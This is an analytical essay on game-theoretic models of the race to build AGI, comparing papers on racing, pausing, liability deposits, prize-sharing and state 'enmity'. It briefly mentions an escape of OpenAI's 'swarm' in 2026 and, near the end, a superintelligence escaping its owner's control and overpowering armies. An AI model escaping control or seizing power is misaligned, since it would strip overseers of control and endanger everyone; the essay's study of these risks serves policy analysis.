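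The strongest case for speed comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers the interests of people already alive. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting because people who die while the world waits can't benefit from any cures superintelligence might bring.

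During a month's delay, people would die whom superintelligence might have saved, but this loss is small compared with the value of an extra month in Gan's race. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.06 percent of the world's population each month. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, that is much less than the 2 or so percentage points by which an extra month at racing speed lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe. If the danger is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the month still lowers that chance by more than 1 point. Bostrom also counts the better lives people would have in the meantime, which makes waiting worse, but probably not 20 times worse. Speed would be the better choice only if labs learned far less from an extra month than Gan assumes.

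## Does a disaster that would ruin every racer make them slow down?

In Gan's model, a lab's fear of its own ruin gives it some reason to slow down, though much too little. Tan argues that near the end of a race this fear has no effect at all, however terrible the ruin would be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, come close to the opposite conclusion, finding that two firms that care only about profit can keep to a safe speed without government help if the shared danger is high enough. Their paper differs from Tan's mainly in what a racer expects its rival to do if the racer waits.

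### How the ruin cancels out

Tan's model has two racers who are close to finishing AGI, and the first to deploy it wins. The AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. With probability *π* it is safe, and the racer that waited (the follower) gets a share *S* of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise it ruins both racers, and each loses *D*. The leader therefore expects

*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

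and the follower expects

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A racer prefers to deploy first if *L* is larger than *F*. Both include the same expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it drops out of the comparison. Suppose the follower gets nothing, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, each racer loses 100 if ruined, and the AI is worth 50.

| | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy |
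|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | +30 | 0 |
| Expected loss from ruin | −40 | −40 |
| Cost of deploying | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −20 | −40 |

The racer deploys even though it expects to lose 20, because it expects to lose 40 if its rival deploys first. If ruin were ten times as bad, the racer would expect to lose 380 by deploying and 400 if its rival deployed first, so deploying would still be better by 20.

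Two thresholds describe when this happens. Setting *L* equal to *F* gives the lowest value of the AI at which a racer would rather lead than follow:

*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Setting *L* equal to zero gives the lowest value at which deploying is worth more than having no AGI at all:

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

In the example, the lower and upper thresholds are about 17 and 83. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region" because a racer there deploys at an expected loss. Doubling *D* to 200 raises the upper threshold to 150 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region.

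The region exists whenever *V*ₚ is below *V*ₛ. Assuming the follower gets less than half the prize, we can multiply out the denominators and cancel to get

*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)).

Tan's paper prints a different condition, *D* > (*πV*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*) / (1 − *π*), which can't follow from the two thresholds because neither of them contains *V*. When the follower gets nothing, the printed condition only determines whether deploying an AI of a particular value would be a losing bet, which in the example is true if *D* is above 50. The corrected condition makes Tan's result stronger. If the follower gets nothing, the region exists for a disaster of any size, and if the follower gets a fifth of the prize, it exists once *D* is above about 8.

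Danger can still deter a racer in this model, but only by making the prize less likely. If the AI had less than a 20 percent chance of being safe, the expected prize would be below 10, so the racer wouldn't pay 10 to deploy it.

### What if the rival might wait?

The follower's loss of 40 assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the racer doesn't, and that the rival's AI will be just as dangerous. Tan defends this by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be right for some races, but the whole result depends on it.

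Suppose that if the racer waits, its rival deploys only with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys and both keep what they have. Waiting then yields −40*q* instead of −40. Racing still yields −20, so it is better only if *q* is above one half. If the follower gets nothing, the general condition for racing is

*q* > 1 − (*πV* − *I*) / ((1 − *π*)*D*).

The larger the disaster, the surer a racer now has to be that its rival will deploy before deploying is worthwhile. It must be more than 50 percent sure when *D* is 100, 75 percent when *D* is 200, and 95 percent when *D* is 1,000. The disaster drops out of the decision completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. With several rivals, *q* is the chance that at least one of them deploys, so it can be high even if each is likely to hold back. If four rivals each have an 80 percent chance of holding back, independently of one another,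 the chance that at least one deploys is 59 percent.

The assumption of equal danger matters too. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe rises with the time spent on research, with diminishing returns. If three years of research bring the chance to 60 percent, three more bring it to 84 percent. If a rival were certain to deploy, but only after those three extra years, a racer that waited would have an expected loss of 16, compared with 20 if it deployed now. A rival might well take longer if nobody were close behind it.

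Tan compares the AI race to a nuclear standoff, where the fear of destruction does deter. A country that doesn't strike first normally survives, so it loses almost nothing by waiting, and the gain from a first strike has to outweigh the whole expected loss from retaliation. In the example, this would raise the threshold for striking from 17 to 83. Tan thinks AI is different because a racer can't retaliate against a rival that has successfully deployed AGI. This gives the rival a motive to deploy, but the rival faces the same payoffs as the racer. If it expected the racer to wait, it would also prefer a payoff of 0 to a loss of 20.

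There are therefore two stable outcomes throughout Tan's region. If each racer expects the other to deploy, both deploy, and if each expects the other to wait, neither gains by deploying. Above the upper threshold, the only stable outcome is for both to deploy, because deploying is profitable even against a rival that would have waited. A worse disaster raises that threshold. As Tan says, this widens the range in which racers may deploy at a loss, but it is also stable for both to wait in that range.

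Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) had already found both results in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme, and if either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. Accelerating raises a country's chance of getting AGI first. If its rival is accelerating, the country will bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice, as in Tan's model. If its rival is holding back, the country bears *c* only if it accelerates, so the full cost counts against accelerating.

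Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that a country on the normal programme has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of coming first, whatever its rival does, and this is worth 20. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates regardless of the other's choice, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, so they are in a coordination game. The cost drops out of the decision to match an accelerating rival because Abraham and colleagues assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's model each lab adds to the hazard, so a lab that slows down makes itself somewhat safer whatever the others do.

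*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely ruin has to be before mutual restraint is stable. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. On this view, an agreement to pause wouldn't strictly need enforcement, since neither side would want to break it, but each would still need to know that the other was keeping it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a race between states to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for the same reason.

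Racing and restraint can both be stable, so these arguments can't be used to predict which will occur, although two racers who have been racing for years have some reason to expect more racing. A racer who says "my rival will do it anyway" is making a factual claim about the rival, and the larger the possible disaster, the surer the racer needs to be of that claim before acting on it.

### A race with a safe speed

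Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more hopeful result, partly because its firms can do more than deploy or wait. Two firms each choose their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises what Fudenberg and Koh call a safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle, at a steady pace slower than the firms' full speed.

The danger depends on the more advanced of the two firms. There is no risk unless that firm is above the threshold. If it is, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm can therefore avoid all risk without stopping by advancing exactly as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

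A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at a rate *β* when its rival does. Suppose *α* is 30 percent a year, *β* is 20 percent, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. (These numbers are invented.) If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 30 − 20 = 10 percent a year. If both pace, it grows by 15 − 10 = 5 percent. Assume also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The possible outcomes for two firms that start level at the threshold are then:

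| Hazard above the threshold | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Only racing |
| 5 to 15 percent a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 15 percent a year | Only pacing |

Racing together gives each firm 5 points more growth than pacing together. If the hazard is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for the firms, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. The firms in this model count only their own profits, so their customers and everyone else might disagree that racing is worth the danger.

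Now suppose one firm is sure that its rival will keep racing. By slowing to the safe speed, it gives up half of its own 30 percent growth, or 15 points. In return it faces no danger until the rival catches up and passes the threshold. If the hazard is above 15 percent a year, this is worth doing even alone, and a race in which nobody ever slows down can't last. If the safety threshold rises at a fraction *g* of full speed, the lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*. (When the hazard grows with distance, a kind of average called the effective hazard takes its place.)

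The range in which both outcomes are possible is (1 − *g*)*β* wide. It exists because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If *β* were zero, neither firm would lose profit when its rival advanced, and there would be no range in which they needed to trust each other.

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff is a hazard of about 7 percent a year, which falls in the middle range, between 5 and 15 percent. A 25 percent chance is about 19 percent a year, which falls in the top range. The limits would change with different growth rates, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that mainstream estimates by AI researchers could put companies in the range where the outcome depends on trust.

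Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, the limits would fall to 2 and 6 percent a year, because a firm would give up little growth by staying at the threshold. But Gan found that labs race faster when safety research improves, since each month of delay then prevents less harm. No speed is entirely safe for the labs in Gan's model, so better safety research makes racing less dangerous without giving them a safe alternative.

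If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, however, the leading firm would have to pause for a long time while safety caught up, and it would still be exposed to danger from the AI it has already built. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firm prefers to keep racing in this case. Two firms are therefore much more likely to restrain themselves if they start before they are in serious danger.

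### What a leader risks by slowing first

In the middle range, neither firm can bring about pacing alone, because the result depends on how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows to the safe speed until its rival catches up, then returns to full speed because the rival is still racing. They calculate that the attempt costs the firm about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits. Their formulas also imply that the firm would gain about 7 percent if the rival slowed down too after catching up. With these numbers, the leader should try if it thinks the rival is more than 17 percent likely to do so.

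In Tan's example, a racer would hold back only if there were at least a 50 percent chance that its rival would too, and it would need a higher chance if the disaster were smaller. Waiting is riskier for this racer than for a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the rival may take the whole prize before the racer can change its mind. The firm loses only a little of its lead before it can speed up again.

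Anthropic's six-week training delay resembles the kind of attempt that sacrifices less. The company can return to full speed in January, and the delay gives OpenAI and Google a chance to respond. Whether they respond matters more than the delay itself, which lowers the danger only slightly in Gan's model.

### Why hidden capabilities matter

A company often uses a new AI model internally for a while before releasing it, so its rivals don't know how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by making each firm's capabilities public only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may respond by racing, but it can't undo that lead.

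The invented example discounts profits at 20 percent a year. If the hazard is 6 percent a year, pacing survives a lag of only about eight months. A small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm to cheat when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At 10 percent a year, pacing survives a lag of up to about four years, and above 15 percent it survives a lag of any length.

The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as those from METR, could shorten the lag. In this model, the evaluators make a slower race possible, although Anthropic's offer to admit them looked like the easy part of Amodei's plan. But evaluators at Anthropic mainly reassure its rivals. Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI's hidden models until OpenAI also admits evaluators who are free to report what they find.

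Whether firms stop racing can depend on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the danger reaches a certain level. The last firm still racing would rather stop than continue alone, so the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, which makes the disaster certain in the model.

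They then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If the firms trust each other very little, they always race to ruin. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, two sane firms almost never race forever. But each would like to stop second, because it can keep improving its product while it waits for the other. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so at moderate trust, a little more transparency can eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, though much more transparency restores it.

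Tan expects that a racer that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out its own unsafe system first, because it would otherwise lose everything. In that case, transparency would calm the race for years but speed it up at the end.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, seems to think he is in a race where trust is the problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

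### Which model fits the AI race?

Four assumptions separate Tan's paper from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| If a racer holds back | Its rival goes ahead anyway | Its rival may hold back too |
| What a racer chooses | Whether to deploy first, once and for all | Its speed, which it can change at any time |
| What the loser keeps | Almost nothing | A business that earns less |
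| What holding back does to the danger | Nothing | The leader can remove it for a while |

On the second and third rows, the AI companies of 2026 look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms. They have slowed down and sped up again, and those that fell behind kept their customers long enough to recover. Fudenberg and Koh are probably too optimistic on the last row, because nobody knows where the safety threshold is, and a firm that thinks it is pacing could already be above it.

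The race may also change as it goes on. If the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement could leave the others behind for good, the companies would face something like the situation Tan describes, with one decision left and nothing for the loser. Abraham and colleagues find a similar pattern when their two countries choose repeatedly over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that ordinary AI brings higher returns when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. A country that cheats at that stage gives up years of those higher returns. As AGI gets closer, the country has less to give up, and the advantage of being first matters more.

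Racers who wanted to restrain one another would therefore do best to start early, but that is also when they have the least evidence of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that think the hazard is below the lower limit have no reason to pace.

### Racers who each think they are safer

So far both racers have agreed about how dangerous each other's AI would be. Tan also considers a racer that believes its own AI would be safer. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes

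*L* − *F* = *π*(self)*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*(self) − *π*(rival)).

The last term is the saviour premium, and the disaster no longer cancels out. Suppose the racer gives its own AI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 50 percent chance. When *D* is 100, the premium is 10, which equals the cost of deploying. The racer would be willing to deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it to keep its rival from deploying a less safe one.

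Fear of the disaster now makes the racer hurry, unlike in Tan's basic model. Doubling *D* doubles the premium. The people most worried about AI may therefore race hardest if they also think they are the most careful.

Tan finds this reasoning in the statements of three company heads. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to rivals whose AI he considered misaligned, and Sam Altman has described American AI as the alternative to an authoritarian version. Amodei's argument is weaker than Altman's, because a company could influence standards from second place, as Amodei has partly admitted, while the worry about authoritarian states would remain even if every company were equally careful.

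The premium can also be negative. A racer that gave its rival a 90 percent chance of building safe AI would expect to lose only 10 by waiting, and would let the rival go first. Tan's cancellation therefore holds only if both racers think they are equally dangerous. In practice, people who think a competitor would build AI more safely can leave the race or never enter it, so those who remain are more likely to overrate their own safety. If two racers each put their own chance of building safe AI at 60 percent and their rival's at 50, but both chances are really 50, each deploys expecting to lose 20 when its true expected loss is 35.

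Tan therefore predicts that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that shows the danger is real, would not stop the race, since it would mostly raise people's estimate of *D*. A racer that trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals would even speed up. A warning shot would help only if it led governments or companies to change what racers stand to win or lose.

The escape of OpenAI's swarm in 2026 was a mild test. Within months, the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slower race, which is hard to explain if the size of the danger makes no difference to them. But they mostly asked for rules, and after the accident METR found that Anthropic had sped up. Tan would have expected both. The short pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic fit Fudenberg and Koh better, because a racer convinced that its rivals would go ahead regardless would have no reason to stop for even eleven days.

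### Raising the cost of going first, or sharing the prize

If racers are in the position Tan describes, asking them to be careful won't help, so Tan proposes changing their payoffs. One proposal is a private liability that falls only on the leader. Because it appears in only one of the two payoffs, it doesn't cancel when they are compared. In the example, a penalty of 50 for deploying an unsafe AI would lower the leader's expected payoff from −20 to −40, the same as the follower's, and remove the reason to rush.

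Tan's target is higher because it also requires deployment to be worthwhile for the two racers together. They lose 2*D* between them in a disaster, so a penalty of 2*D*, or 200, makes the leader act as if it bore the whole loss. It would then deploy only if the AI were worth at least 150. At exactly 150, the leader would still expect to lose 40, the same as if it followed, but the two racers' combined gains would cover their combined losses. This calculation leaves out people outside the race, and counting them would make the right penalty far larger.

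No court could collect such a penalty after a catastrophe, so Tan wants racers to post the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A company that deployed its AI without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the deposit, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan's formula doesn't quite match this design, because in the formula the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 40 percent chance in the example. A deposit that is certain to be forfeited can be smaller, so a deposit of 20 would work as well as the penalty of 50, and one of 80 as well as the penalty of 200.

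That makes the proposal somewhat more practical, but a company with a certificate gets its deposit back, so the proposal's success depends on the certifier. Tan also concedes that a racer might give up almost any deposit for total dominance.

Tan also proposes giving the follower part of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a binding promise to share very large profits from AI. In the example, a share of one third would make leading and following equally attractive. Delaying deployment until the AI is worth 150 would require a share of about 44 percent. The required share rises towards one half as the disaster gets worse.

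Splitting the prize equally would end the race, but then neither racer would ever deploy, even if the AI were perfectly safe. Only the leader bears the cost of deploying, so if both get half the prize, each would rather let the other go first. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because the harm from delay is finite, while the harm from extinction might not be. Bostrom, who counts the people who would die while waiting for better medicine, would weigh this differently.

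A promise to share is also hard to enforce once the winner has enough power to refuse, and a racer will slow down only if it believes the winner will share anyway. This makes it better to share before the race ends, for example by having the companies own stakes in one another, though competition authorities might object. Liability and sharing can support each other, as Tan argues, because each reduces how much of the other is needed.

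### The least cautious racer

Racers also differ in how much they want to win. Polborn finds that they still all end up equally reckless if the risk of disaster depends only on the most dangerous technology in the race. A racer that is less reckless than a rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, so it becomes as reckless as the rival. For racers behind the leader, the danger drops out of the decision, just as it does in Tan's model. It still affects the leader's decision, because going further would add to the risk.

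How far the racer in front is willing to go then depends on whichever racer values winning most compared with survival. In Polborn's example, the most eager racer fears ruin ten times as much as it values winning. With two racers, if being 1 percent less restrained raises a racer's chance of winning from 50 percent to just under 51, even the safest stable outcome has a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the same step raises the chance of winning to 57 percent, that risk is 42 percent. When restraint affects the chance of winning strongly enough, every racer abandons it completely, even if they all care very little about winning.

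A racer that fears ruin less can lead a more cautious rival to take more risk. Suppose both racers fear ruin a hundred times as much as they value winning, in the more decisive of the two contests just described. The formula gives a risk of about 7 percent. Replacing one of them with a racer that fears ruin only ten times as much as it values winning raises the risk to 42 percent, and the remaining cautious racer takes as much risk as the new one.

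It is always stable in this model for every racer to be totally reckless, for the same reason that racing is stable in Tan's region. Polborn notes that racers can avoid this worst outcome by moving one at a time, because the first can show restraint and let the others follow. But the others will show only as much restraint as the most eager racer will accept.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, faced this choice in 1942, when colleagues feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. At first he thought losing to the Nazis would be better than taking any chance of ending humanity. Later he was willing to proceed if the chance was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts anybody could have known the risk so precisely, since the designers of early nuclear weapons sometimes got their physics wrong. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954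 produced two and a half times the energy they had calculated. In Polborn's model, Compton could have kept to his first view and refused to build the bomb, but his refusal would have made the world safer only if Germany had refused as well.

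## When would a state rather risk disaster than lose?

Compton was weighing the end of the world against a Nazi victory. A government that falls behind in AI may fear for its country's survival. A company has less at stake. It loses customers and perhaps its independence, but its staff can find other jobs and its shareholders own other companies.

### What a state stands to lose

A state's gravest fear about losing is military domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) to give its owners complete dominance over countries without it. To dominate a nuclear power, the winner would have to take away that country's ability to retaliate, which no one has yet done.

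Economic dependence is a milder loss. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind in everything from the economy to education. But a country that has to buy its AI from a rival can still build its own industry later, as China is trying to do with chips.

The third fear is that a rival's values will prevail. Vice President Vance has said that if Americans pause for safety, they could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Beijing has a similar reason to worry, because Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

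When a firm loses profits, a rival mostly gains them, but a conquered people can lose far more than the conqueror gains, because their freedom doesn't pass to the conqueror. A firm can also go to court if a rival abuses its lead, while no court can protect a country from a superpower. But a state also has more to fear from a disaster. Anthropic can lose at most what it owns, while a government would lose the people it exists to protect. Since a state has more at stake than a firm both in losing the race and in a disaster, its choice depends on how those two losses compare.

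### Enmity

Armstrong and colleagues express this comparison as a number called enmity, written *e*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Bova and colleagues use an example in which *e* is 0.4, so a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

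Suppose a state can either build AI now, with a probability *p* of disaster, or let its rival win safely. Building is worth 1 − *p* on average, and letting the rival win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the state's enmity. The state therefore builds if *p* is less than *e*, so enmity is the largest risk of disaster it would run to avoid certain defeat.

The state will accept a larger risk if its rival's AI is dangerous too. If that AI has a probability *q* of causing a disaster, waiting is worth only (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*), and the state builds if *p* is less than 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

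| Enmity | Tolerable risk if the rival's AI is safe | Tolerable risk if the rival's AI has a 20 percent chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% |

Tan's cancellation result is that a state with any enmity above zero will build if both states' AI is equally dangerous and the rival is certain to go ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also mention enmities above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory, but leave them out of their model.

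Enmity also affects how careful the leader of a race can be. In the model, a team that gives up all its safety precautions gains one point of capability. Suppose the leader is 0.3 points ahead, both teams know it, and *e* is 0.4. The leader can then take enough precautions to have a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the rival would have to lower its own chance to 45 percent, so winning would be worth 0.45. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.75, which is also 0.45, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

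If *e* is 1, losing is worth nothing to the rival, so it would take almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its own chance of avoiding disaster to 30 percent. In general, that chance is the lead divided by *e*, capped at 100 percent.

Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to gamble, and the leader has to respond. Suppose two teams' capabilities are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities, but 50 percent if neither knows even its own. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42 percent and zero. Fudenberg and Koh found that openness usually helps, but the firms in their model can watch each other and adjust, while the teams here choose their precautions only once.

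### If neither side builds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the forum post from August 2026, adds the possibility that nobody does. A state gets *W* if it wins, *L* if it loses, *D* if there is a disaster, and 0 if neither side builds. *L* and *D* are negative, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *q*.

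If its rival holds back, a state that builds alone gets (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* on average. If it also holds back, it gets 0. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when the first amount is below zero, which happens when

*q* > *W* / (*W* − *D*).

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100 and a disaster −400. The threshold is then 100/500, or 20 percent. Assuming each side has an even chance of winning when both build, the table shows what one state can expect at one risk below the threshold and one above it.

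| | 10 percent risk of disaster | 30 percent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +50 | −50 |
| Both build | −40 | −120 |
| Only its rival builds | −130 | −190 |

At a 10 percent risk, each state does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build and get −40, although both would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless there is some way to enforce it.

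At 30 percent, the state still does better by building if its rival builds, but it does better by holding back if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each state would hold back if it were sure the other would, so the problem is a lack of trust.

The same payoffs fit on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. Losing is worth 0.6, and a stand-off in which neither state builds is worth 0.8. The state's enmity, the difference between a safe win and a loss, is 0.4. It would therefore accept up to a 40 percent risk of disaster to escape certain defeat, but only up to 20 percent to turn a stand-off into a victory. Much of the disagreement over whether states will race is about whether the alternative to racing is certain defeat or a stand-off.

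The worse it would be to lose, the more a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. At a 30 percent risk, the state in the example should hold back if it is at least 58 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing were as bad as a disaster, it would need to be 78 percent sure. The 20 percent threshold would stay the same, since nobody loses if neither side builds.

### A ban or a slower race

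States could also agree to build AI slowly, and then the fear of losing matters more. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, one of the two countries always gets AGI, so a country that holds back has an even chance of losing even if its rival does the same. Restraint is stable when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*,

where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *x* is the chance that a country at normal speed beats one that accelerates, and *c* is the cost that acceleration imposes on both. The worse it is to come second, the larger *A* − *B* becomes, and the more dangerous acceleration must be before both countries hold back.

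In the previous example, if a country at normal speed has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates, an agreement to go slowly is stable when acceleration brings more than a 9 percent risk of disaster. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the threshold rises to 29 percent. The threshold for a ban is 20 percent in both cases. Countries that can accept second place may therefore find a slow race easier to keep to than a ban. The reverse may be true for countries that dread second place, provided they can check that nobody is cheating.

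*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

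### How costly would a catastrophe have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a state that pauses makes its system completely safe. If both pause, one of them still wins eventually. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −*C*, and in the harshest version of the model losing is worth 0.

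If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is about 82 percent. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if *C* is below 1.6, and that if *C* is above 8.9, each would pause even if the other kept racing. Between those values, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. In terms of enmity, a joint pause becomes possible when a rival's victory is less than about 39 percent as bad as a catastrophe, and a state pauses whatever its rival does when that figure is below about 10 percent.

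If one state is well ahead, the two no longer face the same choice. The last column of the table is for a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both states do the same thing.

| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | Evenly matched states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Racing and pausing are both stable | The leader pauses, the other races |
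| 5 | Racing and pausing are both stable | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the cost is 2, the leader pauses even though it knows its rival will race. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but it still expects to win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. The state that is behind risks catastrophe by racing because it would almost certainly lose otherwise.

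Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is easier when the loser keeps part of the benefits and when it is uncertain what building superintelligence requires. If that uncertainty doubles, racing against a paused rival raises an evenly matched state's chance of winning to only 68 percent, and the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

The thresholds clarify how the parts of the problem relate, but they depend on the 15 percent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of researchers. The model also makes pausing look better than it is, because in it a pause removes all the danger and has no drawback except a lower chance of winning.

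The paper's claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely has weaker support. The model depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, and the paper's evidence that they are growing more worried consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments set up in 2023 and 2024. It also includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

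### Could racing defeat itself?

People who favour racing usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

Their first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was happening, in which case it would not be racing; if the project stayed secret, which would be hard for one of that size; or if China expected to win, in which case it would have to be close behind, leaving no time for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the results, the United States gains little by racing, and if they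 can't, China has more reason to attack.

The military advantage also makes losing control more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's if it escaped control. And a state would probably need very rapid progress to gain such an advantage before other countries caught up, and that pace would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

The last danger they describe is that victory might destroy what the winner wanted to protect. Whoever controlled the superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could overpower a foreign enemy, and a secret, hurried project would give voters little say in who that was. This danger makes winning less attractive. If it lowered the value of winning from 100 to 50 in the earlier example, a ban would be stable once the risk of disaster exceeded 11 percent, instead of 20 percent.

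Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. This result would be encouraging if the payoffs were realistic, but nobody has measured how much better joint restraint would be.

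They also give an example that supports the other side. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if it holds back, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would build, since 10 percent is less than 20. But treating the two outcomes as equally bad assumes an enmity of 1. If Chinese domination were 40 percent as bad as losing control and China's AI were safe, holding back would be as bad as an 8 percent risk of losing control. That is less than the 10 percent risk from building, so the United States should wait.

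### The case for racing anyway

Those who favour racing believe a defeat could never be undone. Countries have recovered from terrible defeats, and tyrannies have ended when a dictator died or soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. But a government with superintelligence might never lose power, because it could disarm every rival, watch every citizen and rely on machines that don't refuse orders. Everyone born afterwards would live under it. Someone who believes this might reasonably consider defeat 90 percent as bad as extinction, and would then accept even a 50 percent risk of disaster to prevent it.

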